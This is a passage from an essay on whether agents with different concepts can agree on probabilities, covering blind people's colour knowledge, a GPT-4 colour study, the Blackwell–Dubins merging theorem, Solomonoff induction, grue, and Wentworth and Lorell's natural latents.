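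Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked questions that come closer to measuring credences. They compared blind and sighted adults' answers about natural kinds such as lemons, artefacts whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, and artefacts whose colour does not, such as cars. Both groups judged, for instance, that two strawberries are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. The science writer Barratt reports that blind participants also made inferences about the colour of new objects from the objects' category alone, much as sighted participants did. Nobody could have told them the colours of objects they had never heard of, so they must have learned something about why things have the colours they do.

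In one respect, blind people seem to agree with sighted people on the facts but sort objects by a different standard. An earlier study that Kim and colleagues describe found a correlation above 0.88 between blind and sighted people's judgments of how similar common objects are. But the blind participants were less likely to take colour into account, even those who correctly said that bananas are yellow. Such a person may be as sure as anyone else that bananas are yellow without treating yellowness as a reason to group bananas with lemons. This may be the closest these studies come to a real case of two people with the same credence and different concepts, although it concerns only a few claims and the researchers did not measure probabilities.

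People who have never seen colours can still share some of sighted people's odder associations with them. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who became blind early in life also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, people with and without red-green colour blindness associated colours with emotions in very similar ways, whether they saw the colours or only read their names.

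These results count against Locke's claim that blind people cannot understand colour, but they count less against Russell's position. He could say that a blind person knows red by description, as the colour of ripe strawberries and stop signs, while a sighted person knows it by acquaintance. They would then mean different things by "red" but still be talking about the same property, just as Bismarck and his later admirers meant different things by "Bismarck" but were talking about the same man. Since many inferences about red things follow from the descriptions, Russell would expect blind and sighted people to agree on a good deal.

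The studies may also make that agreement look more complete than it is. According to Mamus et al. (2025), research on blind people's concepts has relied mainly on tasks that use language, such as judging similarity and listing features. These tasks may miss abilities that depend on sight. *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 survey of work on abstract concepts, gives the example of matching the colour of a shirt to that of a pair of trousers. This is easy for a sighted person, but a person blind from birth cannot do it by looking, however much they know about which colours are alike.

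### Learning from text alone

Blind people can still touch a cat or hear a crow, whereas a language model trained only on text has never had contact with either. Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and one such model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, how many colours each of 60 artefacts was likely to have. The artefacts came in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job but was irrelevant or distracting for the other. For instance, a fairy-tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with painkillers.

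Blind participants, sighted participants and GPT-4 all assigned more colours to objects that benefit from having many, and by about the same margin. Another group of sighted people had rated how useful many colours would be for each object. These ratings correlated at 0.84 with the sighted participants' answers and at 0.82 with the blind participants'. The blind participants seem to have considered what the object's maker would want. One of them explained that fairy-tale books are for children and colours catch a child's attention, whereas a sighted participant mentioned the colourful fairy-tale books at home.

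The correlations between individual objects show where people and the model came apart.

| Comparison | Number of colours, all objects (mean of individual correlations) | Difference within each pair (correlation of group averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 (not statistically significant) |

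Text evidently carries a lot of information about how colourful things are, but sighted people still agreed more closely with one another than with anyone who had learned about colour from language. GPT-4's estimate for scrapbooking tape was so far above people's estimates that the researchers left it out of their plots. GPT-4 was already old by 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how closely newer models would match people's estimates.

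The correlations also do not show that anyone's probabilities were the same. The researchers rescaled each participant's answers to remove differences in how high people's numbers ran, then correlated the rankings, so someone who doubled every estimate would have had exactly the same correlations. The model's explanations are also unreliable. When asked about instruction manuals, GPT-4 referred to those it had "seen", although it had only ever received text.

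A model trained on text learns only which words occur with which others, but that pattern depends on what the writers saw. People who could see strawberries wrote "red" next to "strawberry". On a causal theory of reference, the model's word "red" might therefore inherit its reference from theirs, as a blind person's does. If so, the model can learn more than structure, contrary to what Newman's argument might suggest. Someone who thinks that a word can refer to a thing only through present contact with it will deny that reference can be inherited this way, but will then have trouble explaining how a modern historian can refer to Bismarck.

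### How much sighted people differ

Sharing the same senses doesn't give people the same concepts either. *How Much Do We Agree on What Words Mean?* (Lupyan, Piantadosi and colleagues) brings together several ways of measuring variation within one language. When people sort common words for concrete things by similarity, the correlation between two people's sortings rarely exceeds 0.5. People tend to separate body parts from animals, but they group the animals differently.

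Martí and colleagues (2021) asked people whether a seal is more like a penguin or a whale. The 44 per cent who chose the whale thought that 75 per cent of people would agree with them. With a split of 44 to 56, two people picked at random would give the same answer only about 51 per cent of the time, barely more often than by chance.

Whether people find seals more similar to whales or to penguins probably has little to do with eyesight. Seals and whales are both mammals, while seals and penguins both come ashore, and people may differ over which resemblance matters more. Two zoologists could give the same probability to every claim about how these animals live and breed and still disagree about which pair is more similar. Quine's harmony therefore doesn't have to extend this far. Natural selection may have given people similar standards for comparing sights and sounds without settling how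 they compare kinds of animal. Researchers don't yet know how common such disagreements are between people who agree on the probabilities. Finding out would require measuring both the similarity judgments and the credences of the same people.

People generally agreed more on concrete words than on abstract ones. For "energy", their preferred definitions fell into three distinct profiles. Locke had expected something like this. He thought people seldom misapply "red", because they can check it against things in front of them, but often differ over "justice" or "cruelty", because nothing in nature serves as a pattern for these except how other people use the words.

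Lupyan and colleagues consider three ways people might communicate despite such variation. The differences may show up only in special contexts, speakers may quickly repair misunderstandings or infer what was meant, or serious errors may be more common than people realise. The first two would let people with different concepts agree about most of what they discuss. If the third is right, some of their apparent agreement is false, like that between John and Marcus over peak oil.

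### Whether experience fixes words or whole sentences

Russell's theory attaches experience to single words, and "red" should be its best case. But to treat "red" as naming something simple, Russell had to assume it meant one particular shade, and he asked his audience to pardon the assumption. In ordinary English the word covers many shades, and someone can be acquainted with all of them without knowing where red ends and orange begins. The two children in Klein and Kracht's example saw good samples of red but learned different boundaries. So even here sense data don't fix the concept. People also have to learn which shades others call red, from sentences such as "That one's red".

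Blind people's knowledge of colour is evidence that a word can have most of its usual role in reasoning without any matching sensation. They learned about colour from what other people said, and many of those people had seen colours. This fits Quine's view that experience supports some sentences directly and supports the rest through their connections to those sentences. Newman's argument explains why experience must support some sentences directly, but not why every word should need a matching sensation or why every speaker should need to have had one.

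Seeing red may still contribute something to a person's concept of it. A woman blind from birth might give the same probability as her sighted brother to every claim about colour that they have discussed. If she then gains her sight and he shows her two plain cards, one red and one green, he will be certain which is red. She has never connected the word with a look, so without other clues she should give each card a probability of 0.5 of being the red one. Their earlier agreement didn't cover the claim that a red thing looks like *this*, because she had no way to think of that look until she saw it. Once her brother tells her which card is red, she can be as sure as he is, and she can pick out the next red card herself.

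## Why agents with different representations can come to the same probabilities

The woman who gained her sight needed only one shared observation to become as sure as her brother which card was red. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result about agents who start with different probabilities and then see the same data. If neither agent rules out anything that the other considers possible, both should expect their probabilities for future observations to grow together. Statisticians call this merging of opinions. (Aumann's theorem covers the reverse case, in which people start with the same probabilities and receive different information.)

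The theorem puts conditions only on the probabilities the agents give to observations, not on how they arrive at them, so it can apply to agents with different concepts. For example, one agent might think of the planets as moving in circles around the Earth, and the other as moving in ellipses around the Sun.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, illustrates the theorem with two people who watch a coin being tossed. On the first toss, a sceptic gives heads a probability of 1/9 and an optimist gives it 8/9, but neither rules out any range of values for the coin's bias. The lecture simulates a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. After 600 tosses, the two people's probabilities for heads on the next toss differ by about 0.01.

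The theorem covers the whole future and not just the next toss. Let P and Q be the two agents' probabilities for sets of infinite sequences of observations, and let x₁…xₙ be the observations so far. The theorem measures disagreement by the largest gap between the agents over all events A:

dₙ = max over A of |P(A | x₁…xₙ) − Q(A | x₁…xₙ)|.

An event here can concern a single toss, such as "the next toss is heads", or the entire sequence. In the simulation, dₙ falls from 0.99 before the first toss to 0.23 after 600. It remains that high because the sceptic and the optimist still disagree about whether the long-run share of heads will be above or below roughly 64 per cent.

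The condition that neither agent rules out what the other considers possible is called absolute continuity. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if

P(A) = 0 ⇒ Q(A) = 0, for every event A.

Blackwell and Dubins proved that if this holds, dₙ tends to 0 with Q-probability 1, so the agent whose probabilities are Q can be sure that the two agents' probabilities will merge. For both agents to be sure, the condition has to hold in the other direction too. The condition allows large disagreements, since one agent may give an event a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01.

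The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that the agents gave to the data so far, Q(x₁…xₙ)/P(x₁…xₙ). Each new observation multiplies this ratio by Q's probability for that observation divided by P's. Absolute continuity ensures that, with Q-probability 1, the ratio converges to a finite number above zero. Once it is close to that limit, the agents must give nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next, because otherwise further data would be likely to move the ratio again. The ratio still reflects their earlier disagreement. In the coin example it tends to about 1/76, so in the long run the sceptic's probability for the whole history is about 1/76 of the optimist's.

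"With probability 1" also allows exceptions, and the simulated coin is one of them. Both people spread their credence over a continuous range of biases, so they give zero probability to a long-run share of exactly 65 per cent. Their probabilities still merge on this coin, but that follows from a different theorem.

Merging can be slow. QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins with biases drawn from the sceptic's own starting probabilities, and the average dₙ was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Shared evidence can also move people further apart, even when they reason correctly from their own starting probabilities. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* describes two polling experts who give a party's chances of winning an election as 5/12 and 7/12. Both then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert thinks the party chose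 its weaker candidate and lowers the figure to 1/3. The second thinks it chose the strongest candidate in the race and raises the figure to 2/3.

If absolute continuity fails, the agents' probabilities may never merge. Suppose one person is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75. Both give every finite sequence of tosses a positive probability, but each gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads that the other expects. No result changes either person's probability of heads on the next toss, so the two always differ by 0.45 and dₙ stays at 1.

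### What shared observations leave open

The agents must also have the same evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob watch a long series of coloured cards, but Ann remembers only whether each shade was above 60 and Bob only whether it was above 50. Their evidence differs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Agents with different concepts can meet this condition if they record their observations in the same detail, or if each can work out the other's record. Records made in Quine's observation sentences, on which witnesses of a scene agree, would meet it for the matters those sentences describe.

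Nielsen and Stewart also require the evidence to be complete, meaning that it eventually settles every event the agents assign a probability to. This excludes any hidden variable whose value the data never determine.

One of their examples shows how much disagreement such a variable can preserve. Two people agree that a coin is fair, but give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to an unrelated claim G. A "match" occurs if the coin lands heads and G is true, or if it lands tails and G is false. Both people give a match a probability of 0.5. The coin then lands heads, so there is a match exactly if G is true, and their probabilities for a match become 0.1 and 0.9. If no later observation bears on G, they will always disagree about the match, although they give the same probabilities to every toss. Galileo and Urban were in much the same position as long as they looked only at eclipses.

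Some claims are about observations that nobody ever makes. Imagine two doctors who have only seen patients who took a certain drug. Each gives a probability of 0.001 to any patient ever going without it. If one did, the first doctor would give 0.9 to that patient's recovery and the second would give 0.1. Their probabilities that some patient will go without the drug and that the first to do so will recover are therefore

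0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 and 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

These probabilities differ by less than one in a thousand, so the doctors may count as having almost merged. Yet their probabilities for what would happen without the drug differ by 0.8. The thesis that agents with different concepts can agree also covers conditional probabilities, and merging does not guarantee agreement on probabilities conditional on something both agents consider very unlikely.

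### Prediction in two programming languages

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a method of prediction in which an agent's starting probabilities come directly from its language. The agent watches a sequence of binary digits and tries to predict the next one. It considers every program in its own programming language and gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that adding ten bits to a program makes its weight about a thousand times smaller. The agent's probability for a sequence that begins with x is

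λ_U(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(ρ)) over all minimal programs ρ that make the machine U write x.

"Minimal" means that no shorter beginning of the program makes the machine write x. The machine U must be universal, meaning it can imitate any other machine. The agent calculates the probability that the next digit is 1 by dividing λ_U(x followed by 1) by λ_U(x). The probabilities of 0 and 1 can sum to less than 1 because some programs stop writing, but the derivation below does not depend on their sum.

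Let Una's language be U and Vic's be V. A programming language is not a set of concepts, but it plays a similar part here, because it determines which patterns are quick to describe. Now suppose that a translator that lets Una's machine run Vic's programs takes 1,000 bits. Any program of Vic's becomes a program of Una's if we put the translator in front of it. The new program writes the same digits and is 1,000 bits longer, so its weight is 2^(−1000) times that of the original. Una may have other programs for the same digits as well. Therefore, for every sequence x,

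λ_U(x) ≥ 2^(−1000) × λ_V(x).

We can score the predictions by log loss. An agent that gave probability p to the digit that appears loses −log₂ p bits, which is 0 if p was 1, 1 bit if p was 1/2, and 10 bits if p was 1/1024. Adding the losses corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, and the product of an agent's successive predictions is its probability for the whole sequence. The total loss on x is therefore −log₂ λ(x). Taking logarithms of the inequality above gives

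Una's total loss ≤ Vic's total loss + 1,000 bits.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of digits, so over a million digits Una does at most 0.001 bits per digit worse than Vic on average. The length of a translator in the other direction limits how much worse Vic can do than Una. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves a more general version for any agent that averages many predictions. The agent's total loss exceeds that of any one predictor by at most −log₂ of the initial weight it gave that predictor.

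Neither Una nor Vic has to know the other's language. The translator only has to exist, because Una already gives some weight to every program that begins with it. But this case is easier than the one the thesis is about, because both machines are universal. Each agent can express every program the other can, and only the lengths of the programs differ.

A bound of 1,000 bits allows a great deal of early disagreement. Vic might predict each of the first 1,000 digits correctly and with certainty while Una gives each of them 1/2. Or Vic might sometimes give the correct digit 0.99 while Una gives it 0.01. Una's log loss on each such digit is about 6.6 bits more than Vic's, so there can be about 150 of them anywhere in the sequence, or more if Una does better than Vic elsewhere. Some pairs of languages need a bound above 1,000 bits. Sterkenburg notes that, for any given sequence, we could choose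 two languages that give it probabilities with as large a ratio as we like.

A bounded difference in total loss is also not the same as agreement. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) explains how agreement follows from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Una and Vic give positive probability to the same events, so with probability 1 their predictions converge. (Neth adjusts the probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they sum to 1.) But Sterkenburg points out that, for any two agents of this kind, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge, even though the loss bound still holds.

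Sterkenburg also reports that every agent that uses Solomonoff induction in some language makes the same predictions as an agent that averages over a fixed list of hypotheses with particular starting weights, and vice versa. So someone who saw only Una's and Vic's predictions could not tell whether they differed in their languages or in their initial opinions. Halpern and Kets found a similar equivalence between people who interpret words differently and people who start with different probabilities.

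### How a description affects the starting probabilities

The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced "grue", the odd category that Lewis ranked below green, in 1955 to raise a problem about learning from experience. In Neth's version, a thing is grue if it has been observed and is green, or has not been observed and is blue. Every emerald that anyone has seen is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the first implies that the next emerald will be green and the second that it will be blue.

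Whether the first hypothesis is simpler depends on the language used to state it. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (its counterpart, with the colours exchanged) would need a longer description for green things, as those that are grue if observed and bleen if not. The length of a computer program also depends on the language. Neth compares a short Python program that prints zeros for ever with a longer one that prints ten zeros and then only ones. In some other universal language, the second program is shorter, and an agent that uses this language may expect a one after ten zeros.

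Suppose that, under the grue hypothesis, the first thousand emeralds are green and the rest are blue. Una gives a probability of 0.99 to all emeralds being green and 0.01 to their being grue, and Vic gives the reverse. The first thousand emeralds turn out to be green, as expected under both hypotheses, so neither Una nor Vic changes their probabilities. Una then gives 0.99 to the next emerald being green, and Vic gives it 0.01. If it is green, the grue hypothesis is false, and they agree completely from then on.

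Vic could then favour another hypothesis of this kind with a later switch. If he and Una both use Solomonoff induction, the bound limits his total loss from doing so. But as Neth observes, a long-run result gives us no reason to expect the next emerald to be green, however many green ones we have seen so far.

Vic could think in terms of "grue" and "bleen" and still give the same probabilities as Una to every sequence of colours, so using those words does not commit him to expecting a blue emerald. His language affects his probabilities only because he treats hypotheses with shorter descriptions as more probable.

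An agent's language can also affect its probabilities if the agent treats all the cases it can describe as equally probable. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller give an example in which two agents know only that half of all birds fly. Both agents describe a thing by whether it is a bird, but one also describes it by whether it flies, and the other by whether it is a flying bird.

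| Basic terms | Equally probable cases | Probability that the thing is a bird |
|---|---|---|
| "bird" and "flies" | a bird that flies; a bird that doesn't; a non-bird that flies; a non-bird that doesn't | 2/4 = 1/2 |
| "bird" and "flying bird" | a bird that flies; a bird that doesn't; a non-bird | 2/3 |

Both agents' probabilities fit what they know, since half of the bird cases in each row involve flying. The probabilities differ because the second agent has no separate terms for flying and flightless non-birds, and counts them as one case. Each row also follows the principle of maximum entropy, under which an agent should spread its probability as evenly as its information allows.

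Halpern and Koller prove that any method that gives the same answer under every description is very weak. If an agent knows only plain facts, with no probabilities, such a method lets it conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows from those facts by logic. The agent couldn't even assume that two claims are independent when nothing seems to connect them. They propose a compromise, in which a method gives the same answer under some changes of description but not all. It might treat "colourful" and "red, blue or green" alike, but it wouldn't have to give the same answers if someone replaced "red" with "sparrow" throughout.

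These results concern agents that have to construct probabilities from incomplete information. If two agents already give the same probability to every possible situation, as Ann and Bob did with shades of colour, they will still agree after redescribing the situations or updating on the same evidence.

Data can undo the effect of a description only if the agents apply it in a way that lets them learn. Suppose the two agents in the table are about to see a long series of objects, and each treats every possible series of cases as equally probable. They then treat each object as independent of the others, so even after a million birds in a row, the first agent will give probability 1/2 to the next object being a bird and the second will give 2/3. They are in the same position as the people who were certain of a coin's bias. To learn from the objects they see, they would have to give some probability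 to birds being more or less common than their descriptions suggest.

### When disagreement lasts

Solomonoff induction avoids this problem by giving some probability to every pattern that a program could produce. But no computer could carry it out, because no program can calculate these probabilities exactly. Defenders reply that a real agent can approximate it, for instance by running each program only for a limited time. Neth argues that defenders who rely on approximation can't also rely on convergence to make the choice of language harmless.

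His argument uses a construction that Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor whose probabilities a computer can calculate, we can build a sequence in which each digit is 1 if the predictor's probability of a 1 is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A computer can produce this sequence, yet the predictor never gives more than 1/2 to the digit that comes next. Its probability for the sequence at least halves with every digit, so it gives the infinite sequence probability zero. Every computable predictor therefore rules out some sequence that a computer could produce, and different predictors may rule out different ones.

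To see what this means for two agents, suppose that Ann thinks about binary sequences only in terms of bias. She considers every bias equally probable at the start. After seeing k ones among n digits, she gives the next digit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. Putnam's construction then produces

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

Ann's probability for the correct digit never rises above 1/2, because the order of the digits makes no difference to her. Bob thinks as she does, except that he has also considered strict alternation and gives it a probability of 0.01. If the digits do alternate, his probability for the correct digit will be above 0.9999 after 20 digits.

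At the start, Ann's and Bob's probabilities differ by at most 0.01 on any event. If the digits keep alternating, the gap grows towards 1, because Bob becomes almost certain that they will alternate forever, while Ann still gives this probability 0. If the digits ever stop alternating, Bob drops his extra hypothesis and he and Ann agree completely. Ann is therefore certain at the start that they will come to agree, and Bob gives this probability 0.99.

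Nielsen and Stewart prove that this pattern is quite general. They replace absolute continuity with a weaker condition, and show that an agent must then be certain that it and another agent with the same evidence will either reach agreement or move towards the greatest possible disagreement. If absolute continuity fails for one of the agents, that agent must give some probability to lasting disagreement. Absolute continuity has little to do with how similar the agents' opinions look. It fails if one agent gives an event probability zero and the other gives it one in a million, but it can hold when they give it 0.01 and 0.99.

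Neth concludes that defenders of Solomonoff induction face a dilemma. Convergence is guaranteed only for the uncomputable method, which nobody can use, while two agents who use computable approximations based on different languages may disagree forever. Defenders could admit only approximations that rule out the same events, but every agent would then have to rule out some computable patterns in advance, and the method was meant to avoid such assumptions. They could also say that an agent's real probabilities are uncomputable and that it uses approximations only to report them. Neth doubts that any physical agent could have uncomputable probabilities, since it seems able to represent and act on only computable ones. This seems right if having a probability means being disposed to predict or bet in a certain way.

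Sterkenburg accepts that approximations need not converge and concludes more broadly that no universal method of prediction exists. Any computable method would count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction given a suitable programming language and time limits, so the advice to approximate it gives an agent almost no guidance. Every usable method makes assumptions that suit some kinds of data and not others, and Sterkenburg thinks researchers should try to identify these assumptions.

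On this view, shared assumptions are a better explanation of why actual learners agree than a universal method they all approximate. Sterkenburg discusses a study by Mingard and colleagues (2025), which found that neural networks with random parameters compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones, across different ways of drawing the parameters. Sterkenburg treats this as one particular bias, which will help with some data and not with others. Two networks that share it will tend to make similar predictions long before the data alone would make them agree. Quine's appeal to natural selection gives a similar explanation for people, who may generalise alike because they inherited similar standards of similarity.

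The philosopher of science John Earman suggested that decisions about what to rule out may help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart object that this makes members of a community satisfy absolute continuity by definition, when we want to know whether actual researchers do. They also deny that rationality requires absolute continuity, since nobody has given a principled account of whose probabilities an agent's own should be absolutely continuous with.

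Agents with very different concepts are less likely to satisfy the condition by default. Ann, for example, gave alternation no probability because she thought only about how often each digit occurs. If she noticed the pattern and added it to her hypotheses, even with a small probability, she would soon agree with Bob. Updating on more digits alone would not bring her to agree with him, because no amount of evidence raises a probability of zero.

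## Whether agreement on predictions brings agreement on concepts

Two agents whose probabilities have merged may still explain their observations differently. The question is whether their agreement about observations limits how much their concepts can differ. In the simplest cases, the agents agree exactly from the first observation on and differ only in what they think produces the observations.

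### A coin and an urn

Ann and Bob watch a screen that shows "heads" or "tails" once a minute. Ann thinks that somebody is tossing a hidden coin. She considers every value from 0 to 1 equally probable for the coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads. Bob thinks that somebody is drawing balls at random from an urn that started with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". After each draw, he thinks, the person shows the result on the screen and puts the ball back with another of the same kind.

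Suppose the screen shows heads, heads, tails.

| Result | Bob's urn before the draw | Bob's probability | Ann's average bias before the toss | Ann's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 heads, 1 tails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads | 2 heads, 1 tails | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Tails | 3 heads, 1 tails | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/12 for both. Ann can also get this figure in one step. If the bias is p, the sequence has a probability of p²(1 − p), and the average of this over all values of p is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. For any particular sequence of n results with k heads, both agents' probability is

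k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The agents assign the same probability to every sequence, so they also agree on every conditional probability about what the screen will show. Nobody could tell from their predictions which of them was thinking of a coin.

Yet only Ann has a concept of bias. In her model, a fixed bias explains all the results, and no result affects a later one. In Bob's model, the urn starts out favouring neither side, and every result changes it. Ann gives a probability of 0.4 to the bias being above 0.6. Nothing in Bob's model corresponds to this claim, because his urn only records what the screen has shown so far.

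Bob can come close to Ann's concept by thinking about the long run. He gives a probability of 0.4 to the share of heads settling above 0.6, and Ann is certain that this share would equal the coin's bias. If the screen ran forever, Bob could use the word "bias" for the long-run share and agree with Ann about it. If the screen stops after three results, there is no long-run share, but Ann still thinks the coin has a definite bias.

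The agreement also covers only what they passively observe. Suppose a button forces the next result to be heads. Ann thinks the button just turns the coin over, so pressing it after heads, heads, tails would leave her probability of heads on the toss after the forced result at 3/5. Bob may think the button forces the draw of a "heads" ball, which goes back into the urn with another "heads" ball. His urn would then hold four "heads" balls and two "tails" balls, and he would give heads 2/3. So Ann and Bob, like Galileo and Urban, agree about the observations but disagree about what produces them.

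### When one agent's hidden variables fix another's

In their preprint *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from Quine's point that models with quite different internal structures can make the same predictions. They ask what Ann could check about her own hidden variable to be sure that it is a function of Bob's, whatever hidden variable Bob uses.

They make two assumptions. The first is that Ann and Bob give the same probabilities to some observables, which they both divide into the same parts, X₁ and X₂. The second, which they call mediation, is that each agent's hidden variable fully explains any connection between the parts. Writing Λ for the hidden variable, this means that

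P(X₁ and X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Ann's bias satisfies this condition for any two tosses. Once she knows the bias, the first toss tells her nothing more about the second.

A variable is redundant if you can work it out from any single part of the data. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which you can tell from any small patch of the frame. A natural latent is a hidden variable that both mediates and is redundant.

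In one exact case, a dealer picks red or green at random and takes two cards of that colour. The dealer writes a number from 1 to 10 on each card, choosing the two numbers separately, and puts the cards in separate envelopes. The colour is redundant because anyone who opens either envelope learns it. It also mediates, because someone who knows the colour learns nothing about the second card from the number on the first.

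Wentworth and Lorell prove that a mediating variable determines any redundant variable. Suppose Bob explains the connection between the envelopes with some strange variable of his own. Once we fix its value, the contents of the two envelopes are independent. If the colour could still be either red or green, independence would mean that the two cards sometimes had different colours. But the cards always match, so Bob's variable must determine the colour.

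This guarantee holds only for natural latents. Bob could use the entire contents of the first envelope as his hidden variable. This trivially mediates between the cards, because once he knows everything about the first card, he can learn nothing more about it from the second. He could equally use the contents of the second envelope. Ann's variable is therefore sure to be a function of Bob's only if she could work it out from either envelope alone, which is the definition of redundancy. If Ann's variable also included the dealer's mood, it might still explain the connection between the cards, but Bob's variable would not necessarily determine the mood.

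If both agents use natural latents for the same two parts, each agent's variable determines the other's. The agents can then differ only in how they label the values, so each agent's labels translate exactly into the other's.

### A worked example with 2,000 flips

Real data seldom fit these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors, which they measure in bits of entropy. Entropy is average uncertainty. Someone about to toss a fair coin has 1 bit of uncertainty about the result, and someone who is sure of the result has none. If mediation fails by ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits, then

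uncertainty about the redundant variable, given the mediating one ≤ ε_med + 2 × ε_red.

In their example, Carol has a coin and, like Ann, considers every bias equally probable. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, both batches will have the same majority, so the majority is almost redundant.

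Wentworth and Lorell measure how uncertain someone who had seen only the second batch of flips would be about whether the first had a majority of heads. Before the flips, every number of heads in the second batch from 0 to 1,000 is equally probable. For each number, they calculate the probability that the first batch had a majority of heads, and from this the remaining uncertainty. The average is 0.058 bits, about the uncertainty of someone who is 99.3 per cent sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question.

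A rough argument gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in serious doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The probability of that is 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit.

The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The theorem therefore implies that someone who knew the bias would have at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Wentworth and Lorell note that a more careful version of the proof lowers this bound to 0.058 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the theorem's bound holds but is loose.

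The theorem covers anyone who agrees with Carol about the flips and can explain the connection between the two batches. Ann's bias almost determines the majority in the first batch, and Bob's urn determines it completely because the urn contains a record of the draws after all 1,000 have been made. So Ann and Bob could both learn a word for the side that the screen favours, even though their models differ.

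This gives them one shared yes-or-no concept, which is much less than the concept of bias. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent over two large batches. It can't be an exact one, since no finite number of flips reveals the exact bias. Ann could round the bias, but a coarsely rounded figure would no longer explain everything the batches have in common, and a finely rounded one couldn't be determined from one batch.

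### Limits of the guarantee

Some data have no useful natural latent. Suppose the data are only two results from the screen. Ann and Bob both give a probability of 2/3 that the two are the same, so the results are correlated. But neither result determines any feature of the other, so the only redundant variables are constants, which can't explain the correlation. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some feature of one part always matches a feature of the other and the parts are otherwise independent.

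The agents also have to divide the data in the same way. Suppose Ann divides the dealer's cards by envelope, while Bob takes the two colours as one part and the two numbers as the other. Bob's parts are independent of each other, so he has no connection to explain and no reason to single out colour as a hidden cause. Wentworth and Lorell typically picture the parts as separated in space or time, and people probably agree on that separation. But agents with very different concepts could differ on what counts as a part.

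Even where the theorem applies, Ann and Bob may not share a concept. The theorem implies that Ann's variable is some function of Bob's, but the function may be very complicated, and Bob may never calculate it. When his variable is the whole of the first envelope, he has the information about colour in the same sense that a photograph does. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents with limited capacity will tend to pick out natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection. This is a plausible but informal argument about what agents will find useful, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

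The theorem also assumes that the agents' probabilities for the observables are identical. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample for agents whose probabilities differ. Someone sends a random message of a million binary digits down a line. Ann is almost certain that the line works and delivers the message unchanged. Bob is almost certain that the line is broken and delivers random digits. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about 2^(−50), less than one in a thousand trillion.

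Ann's and Bob's probabilities are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure. This is the average extra log loss that one agent would incur according to the other's probabilities, and it is small compared with a message of a million bits. But their natural latents are very different. For Ann, the whole million-bit message is an approximate natural latent, because it appears at both ends of the line. Bob's natural latent is empty, because he sees nothing for a hidden variable to explain.

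The example is less damaging than it seems, because Ann and Bob don't make similar predictions. Ann expects the two messages to match, and Bob expects about half the digits to differ. Their disagreement is also easy to resolve. Every matching digit doubles the odds Bob gives to a working line, so after 60 matching digits he will be about 99.9 per cent sure that it works. Ann will change her mind as soon as one digit fails to match. A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubts that stability is desirable here, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain's activity. Another suggests that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of variables and a probability for each hypothesis. Ann and Bob would then have the same concepts and differ only in the probabilities they assign.

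One partial repair builds the hidden variable from an imagined fresh copy of each part of the data, drawn from the agent's own probabilities given the other parts. In the example, the two agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the variable implies about the messages. A similar bound holds in general, but it gets worse as the number of parts grows. Another partial repair, for agents who use Solomonoff induction, adds the gap in bits between their starting probabilities to the errors in the theorem. Una and Vic's translator took 1,000 bits, so for them the bound would be useful only for variables much larger than that.

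### From hidden variables to words

Natural latents have also inspired an account of what words mean. When a listener hears that a fox jumped, they translate the sentence into values of variables in their own model of the world and update on those values. Two listeners have different models, so the sentence must refer to variables that have counterparts in both, and natural latents are obvious candidates.

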